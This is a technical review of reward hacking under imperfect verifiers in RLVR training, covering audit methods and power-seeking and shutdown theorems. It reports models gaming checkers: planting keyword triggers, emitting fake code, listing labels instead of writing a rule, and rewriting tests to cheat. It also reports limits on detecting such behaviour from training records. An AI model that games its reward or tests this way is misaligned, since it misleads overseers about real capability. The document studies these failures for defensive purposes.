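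The factor σ may explain part of that last difference. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, a verifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 gives a gap of 0.82, and one with the two rates swapped gives 0.63. At 80% accuracy, the second verifier gives the larger gap. This would fit a result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues that false negatives did more damage on the easier problems of GSM8K, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing. But σ can't be the whole explanation, because the more damaging error was different for two models trained on the same arithmetic task, described below.

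In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula predicts for J = 0. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

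The distribution of errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped the rewards of whole groups in a programming task. By Gupta and Joshi's account, flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. This is likely because a unanimous group stays unanimous when all its rewards are flipped, so it still produces no update. When 10% of responses are flipped individually, a group of eight correct responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one flip. If there is exactly one, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

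The optimiser can also make otherwise tolerable noise very harmful. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri that used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

So J predicts the direction of training under random errors fairly well, but not how much noise a particular model can tolerate. A developer who knows that the errors are random can trust a rising reward. This is hard to know, because real verifiers usually make the same mistake whenever they grade the same kind of response.

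### Errors with a trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such mistakes to an exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with each version of the checker and measured their single-attempt accuracy on new sums.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
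| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

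The format error barely mattered because the policy learned to write its answers differently. In the "Certainly" case, the policy put that word before mostly correct working. Soon almost every response passed, so the policy could learn little more from training. In the "python" case, the policy stopped calculating and wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Its performance ended far below where it had started, even though its reward had gone up.

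J could not have predicted this collapse. The keyword checkers never reject a correct answer, so b is 0 and J is 1 − a, which is never negative. The formula treats all wrong responses alike, but here those with the keyword earn as much as a correct response and the rest earn nothing. Equal rewards alone would increase the probabilities of correct responses and wrong responses with the keyword by the same proportion, as in the filter that Li and colleagues describe. The collapse presumably happened because the same parameters produce both, and learning to write fake code made correct working less likely.

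To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that an exact checker would give to the responses containing it. For example, if four of eight responses are correct, an exact checker gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong response −1. A trigger that appears in one correct and two wrong responses then has a conditional advantage of −0.33.

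They trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

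Common phrases associated with wrong answers tended to cause a collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt over and over. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, because correct answers were spreading faster. Phrases associated with correct answers spread together with them, and then accuracy stalled because every response passed. One limitation is that measuring conditional advantage requires an exact checker for at least a sample of responses.

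The "python" trigger also did much less harm when it did not always work. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model recovered after initially getting worse. When it worked half the time, neither policy exploited it and the training curve was close to ideal. If the trigger always works, a policy that always uses it earns the maximum reward on every response in a group, so nothing pushes it back towards correct answers. If the trigger works half the time, wrong responses with the keyword earn 0.5 on average while correct ones still earn 1, so randomness in a verifier can protect against exploitation.

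A verifier with a lower overall error rate can still be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepts approximately correct answers and removed half of its tolerance range, so that it accepted errors only above, or only below, the right answer. This checker makes strictly fewer mistakes, but training with it gave worse results, probably because the one-sided range pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates.

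Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly every answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector did not classify as English, and then learned the arithmetic. In both cases the rising reward reflected real progress as well as an unintended habit.

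Occasional access to an exact checker helped. When it was used for one step in ten, performance mostly improved late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half of the steps, and the policy usually kept producing the trigger, but now with correct reasoning.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, whereas *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable shortcut that was already in the task. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks whether every label is right. But a response that just states "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" also passes, even though it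 contains no rule.

To test for this shortcut, they rename all the trains and cars, leave the colours and other properties unchanged, and apply the same response again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of names fails.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 such tasks to a range of models. GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 and GPT-5 nano on 368, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also never took the shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which had more of that training than Olmo 3, took it 13 times. More reasoning also made the shortcut more common. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

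A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier as the reward and one with the renaming test. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the renaming score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared when the renaming test was the reward. The experiment had one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle.

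For the first 250 steps, the reward accurately measured progress. After that, the model's ability to find rules stopped improving, though it did not decline. Nothing in the reward curve marked this change, so a developer who looked only at the reward could easily miss it.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every response, including the quality of the reasons it gives. Each policy in the task allows or blocks an action by a software agent based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains credentials. The model sees the policy, the case and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. Because only 124,416 cases are possible, a program can check all of them and find which features determined the decision.

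The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation covers). It also deducts points for excessive length or the wrong decision. In one response, the model cited eight features, three of them relevant. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, for a combined score of 0.55.

The researchers then made seven flawed versions of this verifier. They measured each one's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They ran one audit before training and another after it, and the table gives the figures from the second, which also covers the language-model judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each version for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact verifier. The model's true reward before training was 0.731. Where the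 last column has two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no precision term | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
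| Noisy, 15% | The same | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | The same | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Reads the citations itself | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes this check, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score on cases from new policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer in words, so a length check would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier produced the same behaviour.

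The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because nearly every response stated the right decision and got a reward of 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The true reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

Noise did more damage here than the random case might suggest. A misreading rate of 15% per feature corrupts about 80% of responses, because each response has ten features. The J formula also does not cover graded scores, whose averages may shrink by different proportions. The noisy verifiers scored the policy below its true performance. With an earlier training recipe without clipping, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

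The final training reward was almost useless for predicting the true reward. Four runs ended with a training reward of 1.000, but their true rewards were 0.667, 0.692, 0.714 and 0.865. One run with an outdated verifier ended with a training reward of only 0.458 and a true reward of 0.840. That verifier got most absolute scores wrong, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO relies almost entirely on that ranking.

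### What the audit predicted and what did not replicate

The table suggests that a verifier's ranking errors are related to the damage it does. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the relation as

loss of true reward ≈ c × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. They estimated c at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which overestimate quality on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.207 compared with exact training. The actual loss was 0.204. For the outcome-only run it predicts less than half of the loss.

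That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers ran the second audit after these runs and then fitted the formula to their results. Before training, the audit can predict the kind of failure. An optimistic verifier with a substantial selection error encourages hacking, a pessimistic one weakens learning, and one that ranks nearly correctly does little harm. A short trial run shows whether the rewards will become uniform, which would stop training. The language-model judge scored early responses well above their true value, and the researchers informally expected hacking, but the run ended level with the exact verifier. The second audit, done after that run, found that the judge made few ranking errors.

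Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiments with different software, a second model family and several other changes, recording most of their predictions in advance. The sufficiency verifier again inflated citations and lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In the first repetition, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the measured loss was 0.084. Further tests showed that neither the size of the trained component nor the numerical precision explained the difference. One prediction about skill did hold. A version of the Phi-3.5-mini model that started out better at the task lost 0.087, while a weaker version lost a statistically insignificant 0.017.

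Optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error as pessimistic ones in the first set of runs and 3.2 times as much in the second, though the second estimate has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit gave similar results on 14 real access policies, but the task was so easy that most steps produced little or no learning, and none of the losses differed clearly from zero.

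I would therefore use such an audit to choose between verifiers, not to estimate how much harm one of them will do.

### Rewards that rise without harm, and accuracy that rises without a signal

A leaky verifier does not always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), by Chuyifei Zhang, compares training on the original MBPP tests, which accept some wrong programs, with training on stricter ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrong code that passed the tests did not grow over 800 steps. The leaks apparently had no common trigger that the policy could learn, so they inflated the reward by a roughly constant amount. In such cases, the reward overstates performance, but its increase during training mostly reflects real improvement. An audit of 16 samples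 per task predicted where the leaks would occur, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code.

A reward that ignores correctness can also make a model less accurate. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for citations, legal jargon and length while it answered yes-or-no legal questions. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most responses grew to the 256-token limit, which left no room for the answer line that the prompt required at the end. On the few questions it still answered, the model was right about as often as before. A reward that carries no information about correctness is therefore harmless only if the behaviour it encourages doesn't interfere with giving a correct answer.

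Accuracy can also improve when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is 0 for random rewards, so the formula predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

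Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise Qwen's scores. One explanation is that clipping amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models from other families improve too. Whatever the cause, a higher benchmark score after RLVR does not establish that the model learned anything from the verifier. Training the same model with random rewards, then testing it on problems published after its training data was collected, would show how much of the gain depends on the verifier.

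## When training multiplies accepted errors, and what its records reveal

At the KL-regularised optimum, accepted errors keep their share of the accepted responses to each prompt. Some training runs come close to this, while others turn a rare error into the usual response. Two analyses from 2026 attribute the difference to training in small steps on one set of weights shared across all prompts.

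### Inherited errors and amplified errors

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports errors that the models inherited from before training. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and wrong programs reached their long-run share of the rewards within the first few training steps. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests in the main runs found that about 48% were actually wrong, so the inherited errors were not just quirks of the tests. The runs had no KL penalty, so the filter result did not guarantee this outcome. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short.

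Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They received the problem in one file and the test in another. A model could solve the problem, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After this training, all the models still almost never cheated, but after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96.3% of the time.

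The same training left Llama-3.1-8B with a cheating rate near zero. Without the o4-mini solutions, only two of eight models learned to cheat. In another test on three smaller models, a larger share of cheating examples made cheating start earlier. So the outcome depends on the model and its earlier training as well as on the loophole.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that a response passes, and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

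(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

The first term is the correctness gained because more responses pass. The second is the correctness lost because more of the passing responses are wrong. Correctness falls when the second term is larger. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the reward must be rising when correctness falls, because a zero gradient would leave the policy unchanged.

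Suppose 50% of responses pass and a fifth of those are wrong. The table shows what happens when the pass rate rises by one percentage point.

| | Pass rate | Wrong share of passes | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrong share stays the same | 51% | 20% | 40.8% | 10.2% |
| Wrong share rises by 1 point | 51% | 21% | 40.3% | 10.7% |
| Wrong share rises by 2 points | 51% | 22% | 39.8% | 11.2% |

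The break-even point is a rise of about 1.6 points. A model can therefore make real progress even as the share of accepted errors grows, as long as the pass rate grows fast enough.

### What makes the share of errors grow

Moya and colleagues then ask what drives q. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which to move the parameters to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. Along the reward gradient, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses changes at the rate

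p(1 − p) × [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² ]

The second term in the brackets, which they call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so each update reinforces them more as that share grows.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. Suppose rejected programs contain no error handling, correct ones contain some, and accepted errors contain a lot. An update that moves the policy from rejected programs towards correct ones adds error handling, which favours the accepted errors even more than the correct programs, so the leakage is positive. If the accepted errors resemble the rejected programs instead, the leakage is negative and tends to make the accepted errors less likely.

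The simplest case is one prompt with three possible responses, where a softmax function converts each response's adjustable score into a probability. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so accepted errors gain on correct responses only if they already make up more than half of the passes. If a policy is correct 10% of the time and writes accepted errors 2% of the time, gradient steps would shift it towards correct responses, whereas the filter would keep the ratio at five to one. If the two percentages were swapped, gradient steps would favour the errors. Gradient steps can therefore give a different result from the filter even on a single prompt.

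To test the formula, Moya and colleagues built an artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 responses to each. In one experiment, two-thirds of responses passed at the start, and 30% of the passing responses were wrong. The researchers changed only the features of the rejected responses.

| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Correctness as the reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
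| −1 | 1.2 | Rises, then falls later |
| −3 | 1.2 | Rises throughout |

The three runs began with the same pass rate and the same share of errors, but only one avoided reward hacking. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a verifier's average error rate does not determine how much damage its errors do.

The formula also helps explain why correctness can rise and then fall. If the three directions stay fixed, growth in the pass rate shrinks with the square of the remaining failure rate, while any growth in the share of errors shrinks only in proportion to the failure rate. As the pass rate nears 100%, the gain from extra passes therefore shrinks faster than the loss from a growing share of errors.

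Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained mistakes, so copying the hint always passed. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

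The researchers had first trained the model on examples that copied the hint, and copies made up 56% of its passes before GRPO began. A second starting point, where copies made up 61%, gave a similar result. The experiment confirms that sampled updates can produce the collapse, but it doesn't show what happens when most passes are correct at the start.

### How one prompt affects the answers to another

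Li and colleagues study an effect that requires more than one prompt. Suppose a model that multiplies single digits sometimes writes "37", which is never the right answer. Training makes 37 more likely on prompts where the verifier accepts it and less likely on prompts where the verifier rejects it. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, each update also changes how often it writes 37 on other prompts.

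If a fraction V of responses passes on every prompt, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V, before any rescaling. Suppose also that the model writes 37 equally often on every prompt and that each update carries over equally to all the others. With many prompts, the net push on 37 is then roughly proportional to

u − V

where u is the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it. At a pass rate of 50%, training promotes a string that passes on 48 of 64 prompts and suppresses one that passes on 16. Once the pass rate exceeds 75%, training suppresses the first string too. In the more general version, prompts where the model writes the string more often count for more, and so do prompts whose updates carry over more strongly.

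This formula does not depend on how many different wrong answers the verifier accepts on each prompt. But it covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the others were about as large. For individual prompts, the more general version correctly predicted the direction of the total effect from other prompts 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the simple version, which is about chance.

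### The multiplication experiment

Their experiment used the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. The answers have two digits, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 possible responses. On every prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string.

Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted responses to a prompt were wrong. When every prompt had its own wrong string, training reduced this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 prompts had the same wrong string, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. Across the ten runs with a shared string, the final share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. At this step size, the experiment therefore shows that sharing a string removes the suppression of the error, but not that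 it reliably amplifies the error.

Amplification is much clearer with other settings. The table gives the change in the share of errors, in percentage points. Adam, a common optimiser, adapts the step size for each parameter.

| Optimiser and step size | Separate strings | One string for all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
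| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with sampled responses, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

In every row, the shared string does better than the separate ones. Whether either rises above its starting share depends on the step size, which the formula does not predict.

To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network and trained the copies separately. The number of prompts sharing a wrong string then made almost no difference. When all prompts had the same string, the separate copies reduced the share of errors by 9 points and kept accuracy at 95.9%.

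A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the filter protects against amplification, but it also preserves errors that training would have removed. With separate strings, a penalty strong enough to restore the original share of errors therefore lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagree. The leaky MBPP tests accept different wrong programs on different tasks, while the cheating in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem. Copying the hint in the experiment by Moya and colleagues is likewise a single behavior that always passes, even though the copied digits change. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant fractions in these studies, and the MBPP errors stayed level instead of declining as the separate strings did. The network in the multiplication experiment also had only 101,706 parameters,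 and the researchers planted its errors.

### Identical records, different mistakes

Moya and colleagues prove that records of prompts, responses and rewards cannot guarantee that a developer will notice such growth during training, even if the records also include every weight, probability and gradient.

The leap-year tests, for example, accept both a program that returns true for every fourth year and one that makes the exception for century years. Suppose these are the only two programs that pass, and three developers use the same prompt and tests for different purposes.

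| Developer needs | Every fourth year | With the century exception |
|---|---|---|
| The modern Gregorian calendar | Wrong | Correct |
| The older Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year | Correct | Wrong |
| Only the years 1901 to 2099 | Correct | Correct |

If all three start from the same weights and use the same random seed, their models write the same first responses. The tests then return the same rewards, the optimiser makes the same updates, and the models write the same next responses, so the three records stay identical however long training runs.

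- Detection: a monitor that reads only the record gives all three developers the same result. If it raises an alarm for the first developer, it raises a false one for the third.
- Identification: a monitor that labels the every-fourth-year program as wrong is right for the first developer and mistaken for the second. This remains true even if both already know that some accepted responses are wrong.
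- Control: the first developer needs an update that makes the every-fourth-year program rarer without making the other one rarer. For the second developer, that same update removes correct responses and keeps the errors.

Randomizing the monitor's labels doesn't help, because its chances of mislabelling any given accepted response for the first and second developers add up to 1. The error rate is therefore at least 50% for one of them.

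The third limit also applies to penalties calculated from the policy and the verifier alone, including the KL penalty. Moya and colleagues tested a penalty on steep reward gradients under two opposite definitions of correctness, and the definition under which training worked better depended on the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, training both reduced errors and preserved correct responses at every recorded point under the first definition, but never under the second. With a strong penalty, it never achieved both under the first definition, and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second.

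### How little a developer would have to know

These proofs allow every possible labelling of the accepted responses, which is rarely realistic. Anyone who reads a request for a leap-year function will assume the Gregorian calendar, which rules out the second developer's labels. Moya and colleagues say that the results do not mean every monitor fails on every task.

The agent that Wang and colleagues built, for example, detected hacking from the training logs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's language model supplied outside information about what a good response looks like. Everitt and colleagues examined a similar dependence on assumptions for corrupted reward signals in 2017. The limits apply most directly to methods that use only numbers such as the reward, the gradient or the KL divergence. Those methods can work on particular tasks, but success on one task does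 not guarantee success on another.

The assumption becomes more realistic as tasks get harder for the monitor to judge. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an exploratory test in which two frontier models were poor at recognising mistakes in their own programs that had passed the tests. Even the best reader did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's errors. This evidence is limited to two models and one benchmark, but it suggests that a monitor no more capable than the policy may lack the knowledge needed to recognise the policy's mistakes.

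### Using audits to correct training

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training update:

1. Select some accepted responses at random and check them.
2. From the errors found, estimate the direction in which accepted errors increase fastest. If each response had a one-in-four chance of an audit, count each error four times.
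3. Remove the part of this direction that would change the pass rate.
4. Add a step in the opposite direction to the ordinary update.

The third operation, a projection, keeps the correction from changing the pass rate to first order, so any fall in accepted errors is matched by a rise in correct responses. The theorem guarantees fewer errors and more correct responses at the current policy if the audits cover every error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the push from the verifier's reward. It assumes exact gradients, accurate audits and a verifier that never rejects a correct response.

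They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, with five runs per setting.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Without the projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Without the projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

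The projection made training faster but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, the model reached 85.0% correctness after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The success of full auditing is unsurprising. Subtracting the gradient of accepted errors from the gradient of all passing responses leaves the gradient of correct responses, so a correction of the right strength without the projection is equivalent to training with an exact verifier. The result with a quarter of the audits is more useful because it required an average of only 72 checks per run.

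Seventy-two random audits would be too few if errors were rare. If 1% of accepted responses were wrong, the audits would have about a 49% chance of finding no errors, leaving no data from which to calculate the correction. Audits also have to continue during training because, as Gupta and Joshi note, a verifier's errors shift as the policy improves.

Li and colleagues offer some guidance on which errors to fix first. They started with a model that had learned two wrong strings for each prompt, one common to all 64 prompts and one specific to that prompt. One repair made the verifier reject the common string, and another made it reject all the specific ones. Each repair eliminated 64 accepted errors, so the two were equal by that count. After training with the smaller of two step sizes, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. With the larger step size, the gap was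 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair was better.

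## Power-seeking theorems and rewards over text

Under almost any reward, a cleaning robot does better if nobody switches it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this intuition in theorems. The theorems also apply to a model that writes text, but there they imply only a tendency to keep writing rather than stop. Two results from 2026 reach more alarming conclusions, but one applies only if the reward depends on events outside the text, and the other largely assumes its conclusion.

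### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the best future reward the agent can get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets an average of 2/3, because it can choose the one with the larger reward.

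The theorems compare two choices, say going left and going right. Their symmetry condition requires the options on the right to contain a copy of the options on the left. That is, swapping the names of some states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. If the agent also has no other way into either region, going right tends to be optimal.

"Tends" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour going right as favour going left. Models of shutdown usually represent it as a single state with no exit, so almost any other region contains a copy of it.

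Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In their Pac-Man example, going left means death by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six orders, so survival is better in the other four.

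The same kind of count works for any retargetable decision rule. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if some fixed rearrangement of its settings makes it choose survival whenever the original settings made it choose death. For example, a rule with a dial from 1 to 6 that chooses death only at 1 is retargetable. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always chooses death, because no rearrangement can make it choose survival. If n rearrangements work and never produce the same settings twice, the settings that favour survival outnumber the others by at least n to 1. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses this to raise the guarantee for one small environment from half to three-quarters of all shuffled rewards.

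### When to stop writing

A model that can write only the letters a and b, with at most two letters per response, has a small token tree with seven complete responses, counting the empty one. To match the theorem, we treat each finished response as a state that the agent never leaves, with the verifier's score as its reward. If the seven scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the first choices compare as follows.

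| First choice | Responses still available | Chance that this choice is best | Average score of the best available response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | the empty response | 1/7 | 0.50 |
| Write a | a, aa, ab | 3/7 | 0.75 |
| Write b | b, ba, bb | 3/7 | 0.75 |

Neither letter has an advantage, because the options after one are a copy of the options after the other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 99.999% of possible responses run to the length limit, so a random reward would almost always favour a response of maximum length.

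Applied literally to text, the power-seeking theorems concern when a model stops writing. Writing another token keeps more strings available, but it gives the model no money, computing power or control over people. Ending a response is also unlike being switched off, because the next prompt arrives either way.

Responses do sometimes grow during training, but rubrics that favour extra content and GRPO's handling of length can explain this without the theorem.

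If the model instead makes a single choice among whole responses, as in the bandit view, it has no later options to keep open. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate why this matters with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has five possible first moves. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is to climb down. Most rewards that depend on where the player ends up favour climbing down, but if rewards depend only on the first move, four out of five favour a move that kills the player. A text reward is of the second kind, because it scores the response rather than what the response leads to.

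### What the reward can distinguish

A longer example shows how the tendency can disappear. A robot first chooses whether to switch itself off. Then, ten times, it presses one of two buttons. Each button takes it to a different room, and it sees which room it is in, but the buttons do nothing if it is off. The table gives the number of histories that a reward can distinguish, and the chance that staying on is best if each of these histories has an independent random reward.

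| Reward depends on | Histories after switching off | Histories after staying on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| Observations only | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The final state only | 1 | 2 | 67% |

In the first row, a reward can depend on which useless buttons the robot pressed after switching off. There are then as many ways for a reward to favor being off as being on, so the tendency to stay on disappears. That tendency is very strong for rewards on observation histories and moderate for rewards on states.

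The tendency to keep writing comes entirely from the fact that nothing follows an end marker. If the model always had to fill both positions and the verifier could read what came after an end marker, the tokens a, b and the end marker would give nine sequences, three starting with each token. Stopping at once would then be best a third of the time, and the token tree would belong in the first row. Because nothing follows an end marker, the three sequences that start with one merge into a single response, which leaves the seven responses above.

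Real verifiers ignore many more differences between responses. Suppose the reward depends only on the last letter, as an answer checker depends only on the final answer. It can then distinguish three results: no answer, a, and b. Responses that end in the same letter get the same reward, so the tendency to write up to the length limit disappears. Continuing still has a smaller benefit, because a model that has written a and has one letter left can change its answer to b.

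### Nobody draws a verifier at random

These counts give equal weight to every way of assigning scores. A checker for 12 × 17 rewards responses that end in 204, but nearly every way of shuffling its scores among responses would reward an arbitrary set of strings that no developer would choose.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a general version of this objection, which he calls designer neutrality. He objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward. He gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values among these acts would make something other than helping the best act, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

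A defender of the theorems can reply that if most rewards favour avoiding shutdown, a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown has to choose the reward carefully. That seems fair, but it is a much weaker conclusion than a prediction about what agents will do. It also has little bearing on verifiers, because their errors are far from random shuffles.

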